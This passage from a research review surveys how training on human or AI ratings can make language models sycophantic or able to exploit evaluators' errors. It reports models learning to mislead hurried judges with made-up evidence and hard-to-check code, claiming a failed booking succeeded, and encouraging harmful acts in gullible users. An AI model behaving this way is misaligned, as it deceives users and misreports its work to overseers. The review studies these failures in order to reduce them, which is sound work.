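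These results suggest that preference training doesn't always make models sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues' theory allows for this, since it predicts an increase in sycophancy only where the reward favors agreement. Human bias may also have entered through the fine-tuning examples, many of which came from larger models that had themselves been through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't trace this influence.

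*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in one of the same models, OLMo 3. When the user objected to a correct answer, the model abandoned it 12 percent of the time before preference training and 32 percent of the time after.

Yet in the preference data, the preferred answers agreed with the user's view slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9 versus 6.4 percent, according to an AI judge). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer 10.6 percent of the time. By the statistic described above, these data lean strongly against sycophancy.

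Blank and colleagues traced the increase to how the developers had made the pairs. In about half of them, the preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model wrote better answers, but it was also 22.5 times as likely to give in when a user objected. Training on these pairs apparently taught OLMo 3 to give in as the large model did, although hardly any of the pairs involved a user objecting. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35 percent. Swapping the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred lowered it to 0.6 percent.

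The covariance result is consistent with this, since it requires only that agreement correlate with reward, whatever the reason. But developers can't rule out a reward gap by checking their comparisons for sycophancy, because the gap may appear on prompts quite unlike the ones in the data.

### Why more raters do not help

More ratings don't remove a systematic error, as the earlier example of a confident wrong answer showed. They also add little information if raters make their mistakes on the same items. If the errors of any two of n raters have correlation ρ, together they are worth

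n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. As n grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the formula to 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200 under shared conditions. If ρ is 0.1 within each group, the 1,000 raters are worth about 48 independent ones. They chose that correlation for illustration, and nobody has measured it among people who compare AI answers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly AI judges' errors are correlated. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences were related, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6.

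The majority vote of the nine model judges was right on 72.0 percent of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8 percent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent by majority vote. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. More complex ways of combining the votes helped very little, and asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike.

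*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds didn't eliminate the shared errors. In repeated samples of 100 comparisons, the judges' preference appeared statistically significant 79 percent of the time when the analysis treated their votes as independent, but only 52 percent when it counted each comparison once.

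Human annotators seem to be more independent of one another than models are. Kohli estimates that ten annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. But the estimate counts the majority view as correct, so it can't detect a bias that most people share, the kind that training on ratings would amplify.

### Copying a bias and exploiting one

A model can have a human bias in its own judgments without exploiting that bias in anyone else. If an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls a model's estimates toward it, the model is copying anchoring, which can come from imitating text that people wrote. A model exploits anchoring when it learns to open its answers with a high number because raters then approve more of what follows. This requires a reward that depends on the biased evaluator.

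Recent studies have found that language models often reproduce human cognitive biases. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias, and found behavior consistent with them in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of cases. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) attributes such biases mainly to pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.

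Models don't copy every human bias. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), all seven models tested showed anchoring in the human direction, but their responses to framing (how a choice is worded) reliably went against the human pattern. Confirmation bias also ran opposite to the human direction in all seven, though this could be chance, since there were only five test items per bias. A model's own biases are therefore a poor guide to which biases it could exploit.

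In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) instructed models acting as sellers to use anchoring in price negotiations with other models. The anchors influenced the models much as they influence people, though reasoning models were less susceptible. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, however, giving models more room to reason had no reliable effect on any of the six biases tested. Because the sellers were told to use anchoring, the negotiation experiment doesn't show that a model would learn the tactic from ratings.

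A habit copied from human conversations and a bias in the ratings can reinforce each other in training. In the worked example, the starting model might agree with 30 percent of mistakes because it learned from conversations in which people agree with each other. That habit sets p, and the raters' bias determines whether training increases it. An AI judge can also copy a human bias, and other models trained on its ratings can then learn to exploit that bias.

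Researchers could tell copying from exploiting by training the same starting model on two sets of ratings with opposite biases. A copied bias should be about the same in both trained models, while an exploited one should match the direction of the bias in the ratings and grow with λ. Blank and colleagues came close to this test when they swapped labels, and sycophancy followed the labels. But those labels reflected which model had written each answer, not an evaluator's mistake.

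## Evidence that trained models exploit raters' errors

If training rewards whatever raters approve, models should get better at winning approval for wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having people judge models' outputs before and after training, on tasks with known answers. People approved more of the trained models' outputs, although hardly more were correct. A later review found faults in how the experiment trained its models.

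### Judges in a hurry

One task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model, based on Llama 2 7B, had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. They then gave 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, three minutes to decide which answer was right. The judges could look at the passage, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read it.

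The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues designed a reward that imitated how students checked programs. The students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34. Ten students with programming experience then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

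| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column gives the false positive rate, which rose by 24.1 points for questions with the first reward model and by 18.3 points for programs. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which items the model got wrong.

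The model made up evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it made up after training was more convincing. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. Its arguments were more consistent after training. The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so judges relied on their own tests instead of reading the code. These programs could pass every test a judge wrote. In one case, the trained model's program fooled the judge even though it passed only 27 percent of the official tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent, but its error was easier to find.

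The judges seem to have tried at least as hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on questions either way, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct, accuracy improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that flaws in the original rewards were responsible.

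### What the model was unable to learn

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model had little chance to learn the right answers on the question task. The training program cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified about 88 percent as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the passage, so it couldn't verify whether the argument was true.

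This setup largely prevented the model from winning approval by giving better answers. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the resulting model chose the same option, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

They then gave both the model and the reward model the full passages, switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had it reason before answering. In this version, accuracy rose from about half to more than 70 percent, and the reward rose with it. The original pattern, known as reward hacking, in which the reward rose while accuracy slipped, disappeared.

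Restoring the passages doesn't fully explain the change. In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near 50 percent and no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing passages therefore explain why the model couldn't improve, while the newer model or the prompts may explain why its accuracy stopped falling.

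Chandna and colleagues repeated only the experiment based on Chatbot Arena votes, one of three, and didn't have people judge the results. A model that is right 70 percent of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong. For the programming task, they found that training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't retrain a model without these limits.

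Wen and colleagues reply that they meant the reward model to be flawed. People in a hurry can't check a long article either, they argue, so a reward model that doesn't see the passage imitates them. They add that they never told the model to deceive anyone, and that cutting long inputs is common outside the best-funded laboratories. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper didn't mention these choices, but they don't dispute that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead.

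The measurements of people remain valid, since the judges did approve more of the model's wrong outputs after it was trained. The criticism mainly weakens the claim that ordinary training would have this effect, because a model that can find the right answer has another way to earn its reward. The evaluators used in training and testing also had different weaknesses. The reward model didn't have the passage, while the human judges had it but lacked the time to read it. Arguments that earned high reward in training still convinced these judges, who could check very little.

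### Do raters reward agreement?

Wen and colleagues didn't isolate a particular bias, so their judges may have responded to confidence, apparent evidence or something else. Researchers who study sycophancy look for a specific error, a preference for answers that endorse a false belief.

In the influential paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found that all of them adjusted their answers to users' opinions. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions when a user challenged a correct answer.

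"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, to see whether raters encouraged models to agree with users. Whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6 percentage points. People were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

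Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a convincing endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that the reward model favors agreement, because the bare correction gave no explanation. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but the endorsement still won for 45 percent of the hardest misconceptions. The endorsements were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

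Human raters also tended to prefer corrections that came with an explanation, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. These raters were not the users who held the misconceptions, and Sharma and colleagues didn't let them look anything up. Their mistakes therefore show how hard it is to judge an unfamiliar claim, and are not evidence of confirmation bias.

Optimizing for this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N selection made one model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes. But Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and tailor its feedback to their preferences during reinforcement learning. It was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage.

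Agreeing with a user is often correct, so a preference for agreement isn't necessarily an error. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three datasets of human comparisons. They used an AI grader to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched human labels about 92 percent of the time.

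| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Share won by the more agreeable answer, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this 59 percent preference weak, but it is close to the 60–40 split that let training raise agreement from 30 to 76 percent in the earlier worked example. Its importance depends on how much of it concerns claims that deserved correction, which varies across datasets. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won.

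Chatbot Arena's users judge replies to their own messages, so the large gap there fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people who write their own prompts reward sycophancy more. But the datasets also differ in their instructions, their raters and the models that wrote the answers, and any of these differences could explain the gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these comparisons.

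Users don't always reward extra sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026) gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decision tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they leaned, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the person's leaning. Even so, talking to the chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings on average, contrary to what 82 percent of 249 surveyed researchers had predicted. It also made people more accurate on tasks with correct answers.

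Conlon and Schwardmann also instructed a version of the chatbot to be more sycophantic, which raised the 29-point difference to 59. Participants found this version less useful and less enjoyable, so training on their ratings would have discouraged the added sycophancy. The experiment had no version less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have preferred one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be about as validating as users like, and training on ratings could have made them that way.

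### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, using training that included users' ratings. It began withdrawing the update within days because the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

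OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes to the training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user ratings can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

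The update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

This evidence comes from real users, but not from a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used new data and its memory of users, and called its explanation an early assessment. The ratings also don't show why people liked the answers. Some users may have believed false praise, and others may have recognized it but enjoyed it anyway.

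### Training with simulated users

Experiments with simulated users can isolate the effect of ratings, although the simulated users may not behave like people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. (Carroll is also one of the critics of the experiment by Wen and colleagues.)

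In one scenario, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user had no way to see the failure at the time and tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. This is a case of missing information, much like Lang and colleagues' agent that hides error messages.

In another experiment, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or commit theft, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training, even though its developers had trained it to be safe. These users had all the information they needed, but they rated the answer they wanted to hear higher than better advice.

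Real users wouldn't all respond like this, so Williams and colleagues also made most of the users reward good advice. Even when only 2 percent rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to single them out and behaved normally with everyone else. It could identify them because Williams and colleagues had included background about the user in each prompt, describing the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

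The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples during training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the manipulation. Using AI judges to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Williams and colleagues admit that some of the scenarios are unrealistic. In one, users who took up a harmful habit on the model's advice had a good experience and gave good ratings afterward. They argue that the problem would arise even if only a small share of real users gave such ratings. The results show that a model can learn in training to find and exploit a weakness in a few users, but not how many real users have such a weakness.

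Bhattacharjee and colleagues isolated the effect of an evaluator's bias more precisely, again without human raters. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, for which an AI judge tended to favor sycophantic answers. For each value they trained Llama 3.2 3B twice, once with a judge instructed to favor the value and once with one instructed to favor its opposite. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, though some came close to describing it. For social harmony, the judge was instructed to reward answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

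After 1,000 steps of training, models agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time if their judges favored values chosen to produce this behavior, and 36.9 percent of the time if their judges favored the opposite values. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at step 1,000. Copying from earlier training can't explain the difference, because every model started out the same. The effect was modest even with these values, and values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

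### Optimizing against a model of real people

RLHF trains a model against a learned prediction of people's choices. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used the same approach to steer people in simple games in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They recorded how people played a game, trained a neural network to predict their choices, and trained a second program, the adversary, to manipulate that network. They then had the adversary, which didn't use language, play against new people.

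In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and learned after each choice whether they had won a reward. The adversary had to assign 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall. It still got 157 people to choose its target square 70 percent of the time. One tactic was to place the other square's rewards on turns when the player probably wouldn't choose that square, so the player never saw them.

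Players could have reasoned correctly and still been steered, because they saw only the rewards on squares they picked, and those rewards made the favored square look better. A standard learning algorithm was just as easy to steer, though with different tactics. An adversary trained on that algorithm got simulated human players to pick the favored square only 58 percent of the time.

The second game is better evidence of a lapse in attention, because the players could see everything they needed. They had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could decide only when the rare shapes appeared, not how many there were. People made 11.7 errors on average against the adversary, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary showed more of the rare shapes toward the end, when people in the earlier data had been more likely to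 make mistakes.

In the third game, people decided how much money to entrust to the adversary over ten rounds. It repaid them generously at first to win their trust, then repaid less and, in the final round, nothing. An adversary trained to make earnings fair used the same method to narrow the gap between the players' earnings. Dezfouli and colleagues leave the connection between these tactics and known cognitive biases to future research.

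Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, applied a similar method to language models. Their experiments involved 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They trained a reward model on real changes of opinion in 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. They then used best-of-N selection, in which a language model generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and the reward model was used to select the one with the highest predicted persuasiveness.

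With two Llama models, using a reward model to choose among replies moved people's opinions a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, but it also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The gain in persuasion was much smaller for commercial models, possibly because their replies varied less and gave the reward model less to choose from. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations made their claims more accurate but did not make the models more persuasive.

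Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more factual claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The reward model added only about 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would explain roughly 0.35 of the 2.3 points. The reward model must have been selecting for other qualities too.

False claims seem to have been a by-product. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In Wei and colleagues' experiment with simulated jurors, by contrast, training for persuasion led to many more made-up claims. In both cases, the reward was for changing beliefs, regardless of accuracy.

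People who hear more relevant facts have a reason to change their minds on a political issue, so a change of opinion isn't an error in itself. Participants erred when they accepted false claims. The experiment doesn't show whether they accepted them because of a bias or because they had no quick way to check.

### Mistakes that leave no trace

People may not notice when a recorded preference differs from the one they gave. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. Participants missed 91 percent of these swaps. One participant, who had compared explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected answer after the swap as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

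The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were mistaken, or that a model would learn to exploit this weakness. It does suggest that asking raters to explain their choices is a poor way to find out what drove them.

Wu also trained reward models on data with some preferences reversed at random. Reversing 10 percent lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for most developers to notice. When Wu reversed half of them, so that the labels were pure noise, best-of-N selection produced no real improvement, but the reward model's scores still rose with N. These scores were also higher for longer answers. A reward model can therefore have a bias that didn't come from its raters, and a language model trained against it would exploit the reward model's error instead of a human one.

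Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that inconsistent ratings in two datasets leaned in one direction rather than varying randomly. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

### Sycophancy in recent models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 recent models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on about 3,300 messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement. The rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent across models. The average rate was 34 percent when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14 percent when the user seemed open to it.

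Telling a model about the user made the problem worse. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the message, raised the average rate by 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else had little effect, so the models seem to have been responding to information about the particular user.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Their chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and they found no clear sign that newer models were more sycophantic.

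These tests measure behavior but don't show whether ratings caused it. Still, the low rates at one end of the range show that an assistant can be useful without being very sycophantic.

### Bias, missing information or simulation

The experiments differ in who supplied the judgments and in what could have caused the errors.

| Study | Who judged or responded | What the training or selection rewarded | Truth known? | Particular bias isolated? |
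|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | People with limited time | Approval by a reward model, or passing two easy tests | Yes | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | Crowdworkers and a reward model | Score from Claude 2's reward model | Yes, for the misconceptions | Partly, a preference for agreement |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users | Several signals, including user ratings | No | No |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Simulated user ratings | Yes, for the bookings | Yes, but built into the simulation |
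| Bhattacharjee and colleagues (training experiment) | AI judges | Scores for chosen values | Yes, for factual claims | Yes, in the AI judges |
| Dezfouli and colleagues | People playing games | Control over predicted choices | Yes, in the key-pressing game | Partly, lapses of attention |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | People discussing politics | Predicted change of opinion | For factual claims only | No |

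Missing information is enough to explain the false bookings and the hidden rewards in the game with two squares. It also explains much of what the model learned on the question task in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but it doesn't fully explain how people judged the result. After the model was trained with the first reward model, judges were wrong 58.5 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers. Random guessing would have made them wrong only half the time.

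Someone who simply lacks information should do no worse than chance on average, as long as she knows how far to trust what she is told. These judges apparently trusted the model's arguments too much. They didn't know how it had been trained, so they may have assumed the wrong things about the model rather than weighed its evidence badly. With the second reward model, the error rate was 48.2 percent, about the same as guessing.

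The key-pressing game is the clearest case of a program exploiting a human weakness when people had all the information they needed, but the program wasn't a language model and the effect was small. The experiments that link a language model's behavior most closely to a particular bias used AI evaluators. None of these studies measured a bias in a group of people, trained a language model on their ratings, and checked whether the model learned to exploit that bias more than a model trained on other people's ratings did.

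## Adjusting the training signal for known biases

A developer who knows how raters err could try to infer what they would have preferred without the bias, then train on that instead of their actual ratings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to deal with biased raters. One is to avoid situations where the bias is extreme by changing how people evaluate answers. The other is to model how people choose, then use the model to infer their preferences from their choices. The paper describes learning such a model from data as an ambitious approach.

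The penalty for agreement described earlier doesn't require this inference, because the developer has already decided that endorsing a false belief is a mistake. In general, developers don't know which choices are mistakes.

### Why choices cannot separate values from errors

Suppose raters pick a reassuring answer over a blunt one 60 percent of the time. They may value reassurance, or they may value bluntness but overrate any answer that makes them feel better. If the bias adds to the difference in reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, both explanations fit the 60 percent rate.

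| Explanation | True reward gap in favor of reassurance | Bias toward reassurance | Predicted choices of the reassuring answer | Reassuring answers after training on the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters want reassurance and judge correctly | 0.4 | 0 | 60% | 76% |
| Raters want bluntness but reassurance sways them | −0.4 | 0.8 | 60% | 5% |

The last column assumes that the model starts out giving reassuring answers 30 percent of the time and that λ is 5. The two explanations call for opposite changes to the model, but they predict the same choices, so collecting more comparisons wouldn't show which is right.

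*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It describes a person by a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her mistakes. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function, because one possible planner produces the observed behavior whatever the reward is.

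They illustrate the problem with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and think, from the odds, that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he does have them. Watching her play other hands would help in practice, but only if the observer assumes her goals and reasoning stay much the same.

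Without any such assumption, an AI acting for a person can't limit how badly it might serve her. Whatever it does, some reward function consistent with her behavior would have it lose at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the person, and show that preferring the simplest description doesn't solve the problem. If one explanation is that Alice wants money and pursues it sensibly, another is that she wants to lose money and always does the opposite of what would achieve that. The second program is the first with two minus signs added, so it is hardly any longer.

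Some of the simplest explanations of a person's behavior are ones nobody would accept, such as that she wants exactly what she does at every moment. A realistic explanation has to describe her errors in detail. In one experiment on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's Social Security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that an explanation with all such details would be much longer than the unacceptable ones. Standard training on ratings comes close to one of the unacceptable explanations, since it treats every choice as what the rater wants, apart from random noise.

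Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions", premises about what people want or what counts as reasoning well that can't be learned from observation alone. People must already share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

### Breaking the tie with modest assumptions

The assumptions needn't be very strong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would guess that the student underestimated the work. A program that instead assumed the student focused too much on the short term might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so the student could write it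 again.

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn people's biases if it assumed that they plan the same way across similar tasks. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around a grid in which some squares gave rewards or penalties. Some looked only a few steps ahead, some misjudged the risk of slipping off course, and some gave in to small rewards nearby. Half of the 12 also acted partly at random. The researchers then used a neural network to try to infer the rewards from the simulated people's behavior. The table shows how much of the maximum reward someone could get by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards.

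| What the program assumed | Share of maximum reward, average |
|---|---|
| People plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| People make only random errors | 79.7% |
| People have unknown biases but plan fairly well | 86.4% |
| People have unknown biases, and the rewards are known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| People have unknown biases, with no further assumption | 2.6% |

The program incorporated the assumption that people plan fairly well by starting with a planner trained to imitate perfect planning, then adjusting it to fit their behavior. Without this starting point, the program predicted behavior better, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. When the simulated person planned perfectly, the version without the starting point predicted 72 percent of her actions in new grids, compared with 64 percent for the version with it. A reward model that accurately predicts raters' choices could likewise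 be wrong about what they value.

Learning the biases also introduced error, because the neural network planned imprecisely. When the simulated person planned perfectly, the learned planners reached about 86 or 87 percent of the maximum reward, while an exact planning algorithm reached 98 percent. The exact algorithm also did well with most of the biased people, as long as they acted without noise. But with a person whose only flaw was random noise, it reached 9 percent.

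Developers could similarly measure a bias in raters on questions with known answers, then assume that the same raters have the same bias on questions without known answers. This assumption may fail because, as Shah and colleagues point out, people probably have different biases in different tasks.

### What a model of people's errors gains and risks

When a developer understands a person's bias, that person's choices can reveal more about what they want than perfectly reasoned choices would. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges the same way however much she cares about speed. A short-sighted driver goes off the road to overtake if she cares a lot about speed and merges normally if she cares less, so her driving reveals how much speed matters to her.

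In simulations with four possible preferences, the observer knew how far ahead the driver looked. When the driver looked three steps ahead, the observer typically gave her true preference a probability of 50 percent. This fell to 25 percent, no better than guessing, when she looked seven steps ahead.

Random errors in ratings can be informative. If raters make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality, their ratings reveal how far apart the answers are as well as which one is better, whereas error-free ratings would reveal only which one is better.

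These gains require a roughly correct model of the person. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased people as if they made only random errors, the inferences about their preferences could be worse than if the behavior had been ignored. Modeling the right type of bias often produced better inferences than assuming random errors, even when the estimate of the bias's strength was wrong. The people were simulated because the researchers couldn't have known real people's true preferences to check the inferences against.

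*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a model that is almost exactly right about how a person behaves can still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. The proof constructs a person whose quirks affect exactly the actions that the observer recorded, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

If behavior depends on preferences in a regular way, the damage is limited:

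average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person's real behavior and the model of it

The number c is larger when behavior depends more sharply on what the person wants. The regularity condition is roughly that if an action becomes less attractive to someone as she values an outcome more, it doesn't become attractive again as she values that outcome even more. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which even this condition fails.

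Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with data from ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model of the players more realistic, its estimate of where the players were trying to land improved, and they found no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the estimate. However, their analysis assumes that only one reward fits the data, so it does not address the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

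The limit also applies to errors in the reward, not in the behavior of a model trained on it. Strong training can turn a small error in estimating the raters' bias into a large change in behavior. Suppose raters have no preference between reassuring and blunt answers, but a bias adds 0.4 to the reward of reassuring ones. The starting model gives reassuring answers 30 percent of the time, and λ is 10. Subtracting exactly 0.4 would cancel the bias. If the developer subtracts 0.3, training raises the share of reassuring answers to 54 percent, and if she subtracts 0.5, it falls to 14 percent.

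### Giving suspect choices less weight

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a language model to estimate how likely each choice is to be biased. Developers then give suspect choices less weight when they train the reward model. This method doesn't require a detailed model of each bias.

The method multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by one more number, the choice consistency κ. When κ is 1, the formula is unchanged. When κ is 0, the rater is choosing at random, so her choice says nothing about the rewards. Developers usually give every choice the same κ. Horter and colleagues, who write β for κ, instead set it separately for each choice:

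κ = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (t − d)))

Here d is the language model's estimate of the probability that a bias influenced the choice, t is the value of d at which κ falls to one-half, and s controls how sharply κ falls. The main experiment used t = 0.4 and s = 30, which makes the formula almost an on-off switch, with κ dropping from 0.95 at d = 0.3 to 0.05 at d = 0.5.

The estimate depends on which answer the rater chose, not only on the question. If a question tends to trigger a bias but the rater resists it, her choice keeps its full weight. In a small test, a version that used only the question got 9 percent of answers right, and one that used the chosen answer got 55 percent.

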